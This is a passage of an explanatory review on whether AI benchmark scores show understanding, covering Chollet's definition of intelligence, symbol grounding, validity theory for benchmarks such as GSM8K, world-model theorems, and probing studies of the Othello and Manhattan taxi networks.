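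The table of falls described earlier, LOOK-UP, shows how data can substitute for this ability. Suppose we ignore air resistance and let LOOK-UP return the nearest entry when a time is missing. The test questions use random times of up to five seconds, and any answer within one metre counts as correct. With an entry for each whole second from zero to five, LOOK-UP has six entries and scores about 18%. With an entry for every tenth of a second, it has 51 entries and scores about 77%. With an entry for every twenty-fifth of a second, it has 126 entries and gets everything right, though its method has not changed.

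If the test is moved to the Moon, LOOK-UP gets about nine in ten answers wrong and needs a new set of measurements. A rival system that uses the rule that distance grows with the square of time needs to time only one drop. From that it can work out the Moon's gravity and get every answer right. Both systems had perfect scores on Earth, but the rival learns the new task far more efficiently.

Chollet would not give the rival full credit either, because somebody supplied the rule about squares. Programmers can make a system more skilled by building in knowledge, just as they can by giving it data. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied almost entirely on built-in knowledge. At the other extreme, he describes a table, much like LOOK-UP, that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one and could master any video game if its developers could generate unlimited examples.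 OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had a nearly unlimited supply of examples. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of it being opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

For this reason, Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and to list explicitly the knowledge those tasks assume. Testing many skills at once is not enough if developers know the tasks in advance. Chollet published ARC, a set of visual puzzles built on these principles.

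The definition is harder to apply to current models than to LOOK-UP. Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In his example, the learner is the procedure that trains a neural network to play a game, and the finished network is only its product. But finished language models can now learn new tasks during a conversation. The invented languages that Zimmerman and colleagues used existed only in the instructions, and at least one model could translate between them fairly well, so it was acquiring a skill even though it was itself a product of training.

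Not everyone accepts that intelligence is just efficient learning. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be equally valid and that he wanted one researchers could use.

Efficiency seems even less suitable as a definition of understanding. The Nature comment describes two equally good chess masters. If they started out alike, Chollet's definition makes the faster learner more intelligent, but it would be odd to say that the slower one understands chess less. So a model's enormous training data does not show that it fails to understand. It does make skill alone a poor reason to think the model could master something else, which is what most people infer from a high score.

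### Words and the things they name

The third argument concerns meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a character leads only to other unknown characters, never to an actual horse or tree. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) summarises Harnad's conclusion that some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the world outside the system. Otherwise the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them, as the words in a book do for its readers. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

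Harnad also proposed a solution. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, a system would first learn to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories, which would give meaning to a small stock of basic words. It could then build the rest of its vocabulary by combining those words. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can pick out a zebra on first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that this makes Harnad more optimistic than Searle. It also notes that Harnad was criticising only the rule-based AI of the time, while Searle's argument also covered neural networks.

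Emily Bender and Alexander Koller extended the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

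Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment observed only the words. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply to a closely related argument, that a model's words cannot refer to anything because its only input is strings of symbols. They imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano in a single sentence crediting him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this claim to a friend. The claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it can only be false about Peano if Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the same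 sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the name. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man himself, and the ants don't. Luke's knowledge can't explain it, since almost the only thing he believes about Peano is wrong. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts. The people who wrote a model's training text were also using words to refer to things. If the model counts as part of their community, its words may refer too, even if it has had no contact with elms or Peano.

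They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Membership of the community might require an intention to use words as people do, and they leave open whether models can have one. They ask only that critics not demand more of a model than of a child, who uses words successfully without any theory of reference.

The reply rebuts the claim that reference requires direct experience, but it does so by setting a very low bar for reference. Luke refers to Peano even though he would fail an exam about him, and Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model might refer to things while being "totally incompetent" about them. They also note that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, about what a system can learn from text. A sceptic can therefore grant that a model's word "bear" refers to bears and still doubt that the model knows how to deal with a bear.

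### Moved goalposts and idealised humans

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, after every success, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the critics were right that the machines were not thinking, but had been wrong to assume that the tests required it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning and several kinds of learning. People do use these abilities, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of them, and its methods were useless for anything except similar board games.

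The view that a high score can come without competence is a good answer about chess, but it becomes an excuse if critics can use it to dismiss any test after a machine has passed. Sometimes a test does turn out to be worse than its designers believed. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports that the Winograd schemas contained statistical clues to the right answers. A critic who points to a flaw like that has given a reason for changing the standard. Chollet goes further by saying beforehand that success would mean learning a broad range of tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen.

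In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics of neural networks may see a flaw in a machine when people have much the same flaw and prefer not to notice it. He attributes this to "anthropofabulation", his word for the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human abilities, which he first used about research on animals.

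One of Fodor's examples is open to this objection. In one experiment, researchers inserted a mistake near the start of a model's written reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, the model still gave the same final answer more than 60% of the time, so Fodor concludes that much of the reasoning was rationalisation. People also make up reasons for decisions they have already reached. The experiment shows that the model's written reasoning is unreliable, but without a comparable test on people, it doesn't show that the model falls short of a human.

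Sceptics can answer Buckner's objection by testing people on the same task, and some have. Fodor cites a study in which ChatGPT was better than people at recognising grammatical sentences but right about only 35% of ungrammatical ones, compared with 75% for people. The study measured people's actual performance, including their mistakes, rather than assuming an idealised standard. Such comparisons soon become outdated, however, because they apply only to the model tested.

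### Predictions that models have overtaken

Many sceptics doubted what success would show, but also predicted that models would fail, and several of those predictions were wrong. Bender and Koller found that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no pure language model would manage this. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in the same year as their paper, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Chatbots also now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could say that the models are repeating what people wrote about bears, which the octopus in their thought experiment never had a chance to read. But if more reading is enough to produce the advice, the octopus failed because it had read too little, not because it had no contact with bears.

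Similarly, a reader of AI Snake Oil gave Mitchell's reworded exam question to GPT-4, which answered correctly every time. Mitchell's test was still worth doing because it showed that ChatGPT's A+ was misleading, but it exposed a weakness in one model.

In February 2025, Fodor raised doubts about stronger systems. He argued that models trained to reason step by step were matching and recombining steps from their training data, and that this would not make them reliable on new kinds of problems. He also doubted that FrontierMath, a set of new and difficult mathematics problems, could reveal real insight, because answers are graded only on the final number. The proofs of 2026 have made both doubts outdated in mathematics, because the problems were open and mathematicians or a computer checked the reasoning as well as the result. Fodor could still say that the models recombined known steps, though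 according to Thomas Bloom most new mathematics does the same.

A 2022 prediction by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning is harder to score. They wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if training continued "until the heat death of the universe". Mitchell explains in The Yale Review that chatbots are no longer simply language models, because developers now give them extensive further training, much of it based on human ratings of their answers. The chatbots' successes therefore don't refute the prediction, but the prediction also gives little guidance about the systems people use. Optimists have done no better at forecasting. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and ten years later there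 was a shortage of radiologists.

The sceptical claims that have lasted did not depend on models scoring low. Chollet's definition is compatible with any level of skill, and the argument about borrowed tests is compatible with a model getting full marks on the bar exam. Higher exam results could not refute the claim that such marks are poor evidence of legal ability. Testing that claim would require comparing models' marks with how well they handle legal work.

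## The view that a score means only what its evidence supports

Comparing models' exam marks with their later legal work is an example of what psychologists call validation. Researchers who apply this practice to AI think that a benchmark score is evidence, and that its strength depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of school mathematics problems. It takes little more evidence to conclude that the model will solve most other problems of that kind, but much more to conclude that it can reason mathematically, and different evidence to conclude that it can check a builder's estimate. On this view, calling a test valid makes sense only if one specifies the conclusion it is meant to support.

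### Measuring what nobody can observe

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to check a test of a construct, their term for an attribute such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. In their example, students who score high on a test also tend to have sweatier palms when told they have failed an exam (a correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students hate failing too. Anxiety is the better explanation if further studies find that high scorers also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly under electric shocks, and that scores have almost nothing to do with social class or career aims.

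This reasoning needs a theory that predicts what anxiety should and should not be associated with. Cronbach and Meehl called these linked predictions a nomological network. If the predictions keep failing, the tester has to give up the claim about the test or change the theory. In *On construct validity*, Smith therefore describes validating such a measure as basic theory testing.

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the various kinds of validity are kinds of evidence for a single judgement, which concerns the interpretation of a score rather than the test itself. Michael Kane later proposed writing out each step from the score to the conclusion and checking each one. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) draw on both men's work and argue that scores on their benchmark reflect performance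 and not competence, despite the word "understanding" in the title.

### The evidence for one mathematics benchmark

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021 to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model has to work out a numerical answer to each one.

Content validity is the degree to which the questions are a fair sample of the subject. GSM8K covers arithmetic word problems well, but mathematical reasoning also includes geometry and proof, so its questions don't support a claim about all of mathematical reasoning. Poor sampling can be harder to spot. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that people who write exams for students without calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on such an exam would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Usually someone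 who knows the subject has to check the questions. Schroeder and colleagues had one language model write science questions and three others vet them, but a former science teacher still found that the questions did not match the curriculum perfectly.

Criterion validity is agreement with some outside measure that people already care about. Teachers could grade the same models' full written solutions to other problems, and researchers could check whether the models with the best grades also have the best GSM8K scores. If the outside measure comes later, this is predictive validity. For example, a GSM8K score might predict how often a model will catch mistakes in household accounts. (Scores on medical and coding tests have sometimes failed to predict results in practice.)

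No outside measure of general "mathematical reasoning" is good enough to serve as the standard, so researchers also compare tests with one another. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree. For example, models that do well on GSM8K should also do well on MATH, a set of competition problems. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. If a geography quiz ranked models in the same order as GSM8K, the GSM8K score might only show which models are better in general.

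A test's correlation with something it isn't meant to measure can put an upper limit on its validity. Suppose GSM8K scores correlated at 0.40 with a reading test that involves no numbers. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in GSM8K scores would be unrelated to mathematical reasoning, if we define that as separate from reading. Cronbach and Meehl make the same calculation for a test of creativity.

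*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared thousands of models on 19 short tasks, and the table gives the pairs of tasks Kearns highlights as most and least similar. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives median correlations for well-known benchmarks, grouped into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. All the figures are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order.

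| Tests compared | Rank correlation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks about recalling the properties of listed things | 0.93 | Strong convergence |
| A task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying | 0.11 | Clear discrimination |
| Median pair of benchmarks from the same category | 0.79 | Convergence |
| Median pair of benchmarks from different categories | 0.68 | Weak discrimination |

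The two individual tasks with a correlation of 0.11 show that scores on one test can be nearly unrelated to scores on another. But the median correlations matter more to anyone reading a leaderboard, and they differ by only 0.11. Scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate with scores on a coding benchmark almost as strongly as with scores on another mathematics benchmark.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same problem with a more detailed method. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, and dropped eight benchmarks that ranked the models unreliably. For pairs of benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, they tried to predict which questions each model would get right, once using a single ability per model and once using a separate ability for each benchmark. For pairs of reasoning benchmarks, separate abilities improved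 the predictions by an average of 0.016, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, the improvement was only 0.011. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" named different abilities, the mixed pairs should have improved more than the reasoning pairs.

The method can find a difference when there is one. Some safety benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, the improvement was 0.062.

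Desai and colleagues also found that the way a benchmark collects and scores answers predicted its agreement with other benchmarks about twice as strongly as the concept it was supposed to measure did. Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores agree more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

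### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often designers provide any of this evidence. They ran a keyword search on 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which left 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that were not about new tests of what language models can do, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those papers and kept 445. For each one, they answered the same questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its designers' claims.

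Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested. At least 27% chose some questions because they were easy to obtain, and 38.2% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

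Some of these figures are more reliable than others, because reviewers can easily check whether a paper contains a statistical test but have to judge whether a definition is "contested". When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be good even if its designers never argued for it. The review left out tests that companies publish without going through a conference, including some of the most widely quoted.

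Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative questions, explain the limits of any reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study the errors models make, and justify the link between the test and the ability. Measuring only the intended ability can be hard. In one benchmark that Desai and colleagues tried, the instructions required one-word replies, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on those questions.

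GSM8K does fairly well by these standards. Its designers wrote new problems and gave their own model a calculator, so that slips in arithmetic would not look like failures of reasoning. But they did not analyse errors or separate the difficulty of reading a problem from that of solving it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning.

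### Estimating abilities from thousands of models

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to infer from the scores themselves which abilities they depend on. The data were results for 4,395 downloadable models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

The first step corrects for guessing, since 75% is less impressive on a task with two options than on a task with five. If $B$ is a model's score and $c$ is the score that guessing would give, the corrected score, before some rescaling for each task, is

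$$\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}$$

The formula converts a score of 75% to 0 on questions with two answer options and to 0.79 on questions with five. It also spreads out scores near the top, where a further point is harder to gain.

The second step treats each corrected score as a mixture of a few underlying abilities. In matrix form,

$$B' = LF + E$$

where $B'$ contains the corrected scores, $F$ contains each model's level of each ability, and $L$ records how heavily each task draws on each ability. $E$ is for whatever is peculiar to one task, such as confusing instructions. Nobody tells the computer what the abilities are. It looks for values of $L$ and $F$ that reproduce the pattern of correlations, and a comparison with random data suggested using five abilities.

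The third step brings in size. Larger models do better at most things, and Kearns suspected that earlier studies had found "general ability" factors that were really size under another name. So the full method makes each ability depend partly on the number of parameters $n$, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

$$F = w\log n + \epsilon$$

Here $w$ is how strongly each ability rises with size, and $\epsilon$ is the part that size does not explain.

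A standard analysis, without the guessing correction or the size term, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the full method, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. The results don't quite support this, because a version with the guessing correction but no size term gave nearly the same percentages (41%, 37% and 14%). The guessing correction therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

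To test the method on unseen results, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower 80% of scores on the missing task to estimate how it related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from model size alone, and the method was more accurate on all 19 tasks. So the estimated abilities contain information that size does not.

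The evidence that it improves on the best rival method is much weaker. That method also extracts abilities from scores but doesn't account for errors specific to one task, and its average error was 1.473. The difference in error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task on ordering events.

The names for the abilities are also uncertain. The largest factor matters most for counting and simple parsing, the next for reasoning steps and sarcasm, and the third for following long chains of changes. Kearns chose these descriptions after seeing the results, and someone else might choose others. Every task was multiple-choice, so the study can't show whether the same abilities would explain written answers.

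Other researchers summarise a model's ability with a single number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a general capability index that covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several benchmarks, so it can compare two models that never took the same one. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low number despite being very capable in its field.

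Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, asks when benchmark scores are legitimate measurements. Measurement theory allows a numerical scale only if the things being measured already have an order that numbers can represent. Lengths have one, because if one stick is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is always longer than the third. "At least as capable as" may not give such an order. If one model is better at algebra and another at geometry, someone has to decide how much each subject counts before either model can rank higher overall. Perrier concludes that what we count as AI capability depends partly on how we choose to measure it.

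### Size and shared training data

Critics can say that benchmark scores correlate across models simply because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank them similarly. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures. A comparison that runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will show high agreement between almost any pair of benchmarks.

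Researchers can answer part of this by removing the effect of model size. When Kearns did so, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only part of the agreement. Abilities also improve with size at different rates. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the ability to follow instructions is only weakly related to model size and the amount of training data.

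Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Gold vs. Translation*. Developers often test models in smaller languages with a machine translation of MMLU, and the study examined whether this is a good substitute for tests written in those languages. The researchers gave 29 models both kinds of test in seven pairings, then checked whether the translated score predicted the local score better than a model's size and its reading ability in the language already did. It clearly did in four pairings, and the evidence was marginal in two.

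The clearest success was a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, which cover much the same school and professional subjects as MMLU. The failure was a test of facts about Sweden, but it was also the only test with open-ended answers, so the format may partly explain the failure. Even so, the results show that a score can carry information beyond model size, though how much depends on what someone wants to predict.

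Shared training data is a harder problem, since scores on GSM8K and MATH may correlate only because both tests resemble the same mathematics websites. Using tests that look as different as possible helps, but an experiment would be better. Cronbach and Meehl suggest checking whether pupils who do better on a test after coaching also do better at school. Researchers could likewise train a model on extra word problems and see whether it also gets better at finding mistakes in invoices. If only its GSM8K score rises, that score is a poor measure of mathematical reasoning. Kearns's method can't settle this, because it uses only existing scores.

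Even a perfect set of correlations would describe how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. For example, a company with a large budget can buy good data for both mathematics and coding. Its models will then do well at both, even if nothing inside them connects the two.

### Whether the view needs a definition of understanding

Validity theory doesn't say what understanding is, but Cronbach and Meehl would argue that science often starts without a definition. People once judged temperature only by touch. Thermometers agreed roughly with touch but gave more regular results, and a theory of moving molecules later explained why. By then people trusted the thermometer over their hands. Researchers could likewise start with a rough idea of what someone who understands fractions should be able to do, such as finding the mistake in a faulty solution or noticing that a problem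 leaves out a number it needs, and revise that idea as results came in.

This works only if people accept roughly the same theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree in much the same way about the falling objects, since one treats performance as part of understanding and the other only as a sign of it. Validation can show each of them whether a test fits their own account, but not which account to accept.

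Researchers also disagree about where a theory of machine abilities should come from. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) starts from a theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is linked to working memory. A model that reasons extremely well but has very poor working memory would then conflict with that theory. Kearns thinks it is a mistake to apply whole theories of human abilities to models, because models differ from people in important ways, such as how predictably they improve with size. An earlier attempt that Kearns describes supports this view. Two researchers tried to sort results from the same leaderboard into human categories such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and could not get an acceptable fit. Anyone who uses "reasoning" for both people and models therefore has to show that the word means the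 same thing for both.

Psychologists have not fully solved the problem for people either. *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) says it is unclear what criteria a measure has to meet, which lets critics change the criteria once a measure has met them. Cronbach and Meehl offer some protection against this by asking how valid a test is, rather than whether it is valid, and by requiring the tester to state a theory that results could contradict. It would be fair to ask anyone who denies that GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning to state such a theory too.

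## The view that understanding depends on a model inside the system

On a model-based account, understanding depends on how a system works internally, which correlations between benchmarks don't show. The account usually requires the system to have a world model. Dr Decode, who preferred the formula for falling objects to the more accurate table, holds a version of this view. On this view, two systems with equal scores can differ in how much they understand.

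*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how a program can do well on a test of legal moves without representing the game. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A program that picks columns at random, and keeps no record of the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A program that represents the grid by counting the discs in each column does so in all of them, so the test would hardly distinguish the two.

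### Information that a network contains and information that it uses

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from those numbers. For example, if the network's input is a list of moves in a board game, a probe might predict whether a particular square holds a black disc. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the fact is decodable from the network.

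A probe can decode information that the network does not use. In the vaccine store described earlier, an inspector could have read "warm since noon" in the system's record, but the step that released the delivery never used the record. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several different descriptions of the world may be decodable from the same numbers, and a probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. A powerful enough probe could also learn the game's rules and reconstruct the board from a list of moves alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that it can then be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or the two together. Using a simple probe reduces this worry, as does checking that the same probe fails on an untrained network.

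Interventions test more directly whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change the network's internal numbers so that the probe would show a white disc in place of a black one, then let the network continue. If its predicted moves change to fit the altered board, the network was using that information. This is the same check as changing the temperature reading in the vaccine store and seeing what else changes. Interventions can mislead too, because an edit may put a network into a state that no real input would produce.

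This kind of test has worked on at least one strong system not built for research. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess program of its time. They found that it represents the best moves for future turns, and that in certain positions these representations are crucial to the move it chooses. In other positions, the program may use simpler rules.

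### Theorems that connect competence with a world model

Some researchers think they can show that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model, whatever its design. Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A world model here means an estimate of these probabilities.

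The agent receives goals made of several sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. It counts as competent if, for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can estimate each $p$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

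Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.19 of that value. With 101 sub-goals it is within 0.06, and with 1,001 it is within 0.02.

The proof uses bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 80% of attempts. Before trying the door 100 times, the robot must press a blue button or a red one. Blue wins if the door opens at most $k$ times, and red wins if it opens more than $k$ times. Red is much the better choice when $k$ is 50, and blue is when $k$ is 95. An optimal robot therefore switches from red to blue when $k$ reaches about 80. By trying each value of $k$ and watching for the switch, an observer can learn how often the door opens without asking the robot for a probability. A robot that sometimes makes poor choices may switch a little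 early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The theorem applies only to goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's next step decides whether it succeeds, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent has to pick the best action but doesn't need to represent how likely that action is to work.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that, at least in a small artificial world, the result does not require agents to be competent at every goal.

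Two later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. For random agents it requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because the robot could toss a coin to choose a button and achieve at least half the best possible success rate without any information about the door.

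Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good performance on average. In Nayebi's version, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a series of actions. Let $m$ be the distance between the event's true probability and one half, and $w$ the probability that the agent bets on the wrong side. Then the share of achievable success that the agent loses is

$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

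If the event has a probability of 0.8, $m$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is three quarters of $w$. An agent that loses 3% of the achievable success must therefore bet correctly 96% of the time. Such bets show only which side of 50% a probability lies on. To find out whether an agent treats an event as 60% or 90% likely, an observer has to offer it a choice between betting on that event and betting on lotteries with known odds.

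Nayebi uses the same reasoning to show that some agents need memory. Suppose two batches of vaccine are both at 5°C now, but one spent the afternoon at 14°C. A bet that a batch is usable has a 90% chance of winning for the batch that stayed cold and a 10% chance for the one that warmed up. An agent whose internal state is the same in both cases has to bet the same way on both, so it wins 50% of the time on average when it could have won 90%. If the tests include both batches, an agent that performs well must have a different internal state for each.

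Because of that proviso, success on a narrow benchmark does not meet the theorems' conditions. On a multiple-choice exam, each question is a one-step goal, and the answer does not affect the next question. The questions also cover only a few of the distinctions that matter in the subject. Nayebi writes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. For example, if the stock in a vaccine benchmark never warmed up, a system could ignore its thermometer and still get full marks. The theorems support much stronger conclusions about an agent that pursues many long and varied goals in one environment.

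Even then, they would not satisfy Dr Decode. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to an agent of any design, including an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. An observer could recover the probabilities from that table too. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved that a world model is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses one to plan. Researchers have to examine particular systems to find out how they produce their behaviour.

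### The Othello network

The best-known case is a network that predicts moves in Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and Othello has far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

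Li's team could decode the board with a complex probe but not with a simple one. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found that a simple probe works if it is trained to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network represented each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. So a probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong description of the board.

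The network also uses its internal board to choose moves. When Baldwin (2024) edited that board in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, almost all the network's moves were legal on the edited version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy by a method that needs no labelled positions. Recovering the board therefore does not depend on one network or one kind of probe.

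The network's method for working out the board is less impressive. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the network seems to combine many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of applying one general procedure for flipping discs. A commenter replied that this may be close to the best possible method for a network of that design, which has a fixed number of layers to process a whole game. That seems a reasonable defence, since a representation of the board can be accurate even if the method that produced it is inelegant.

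Researchers have also tested whether the board is available to the network for anything except predicting moves. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 labelled examples. If the network relied on the board, it should have given the same answer to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, an Othello-trained network scored 0.70, while a network of the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained network did worse than the other at giving different answers to different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which were all that its original training had required it to predict.

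The same study also contains contrary evidence. When the networks learned to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the Othello-trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training on moves had therefore helped it with a different question about the board. The arbitrary labels may have been a poor test of this, because no natural question about Othello has an answer that varies at random from one position to the next.

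### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that gives excellent directions has learned a map. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way stretches of street, and turned taxi journeys into lists such as "east, north, north". They trained one network on the shortest routes between pairs of places, another on routes that were shortest under made-up traffic conditions, and a third on random wandering. All three produced valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of pairs.

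The researchers also tested whether these abilities were consistent with each other. Two journeys that have reached the same corner and have the same destination should have the same possible continuations. They also made random detours by replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, which a driver with a map would handle by finding another route.

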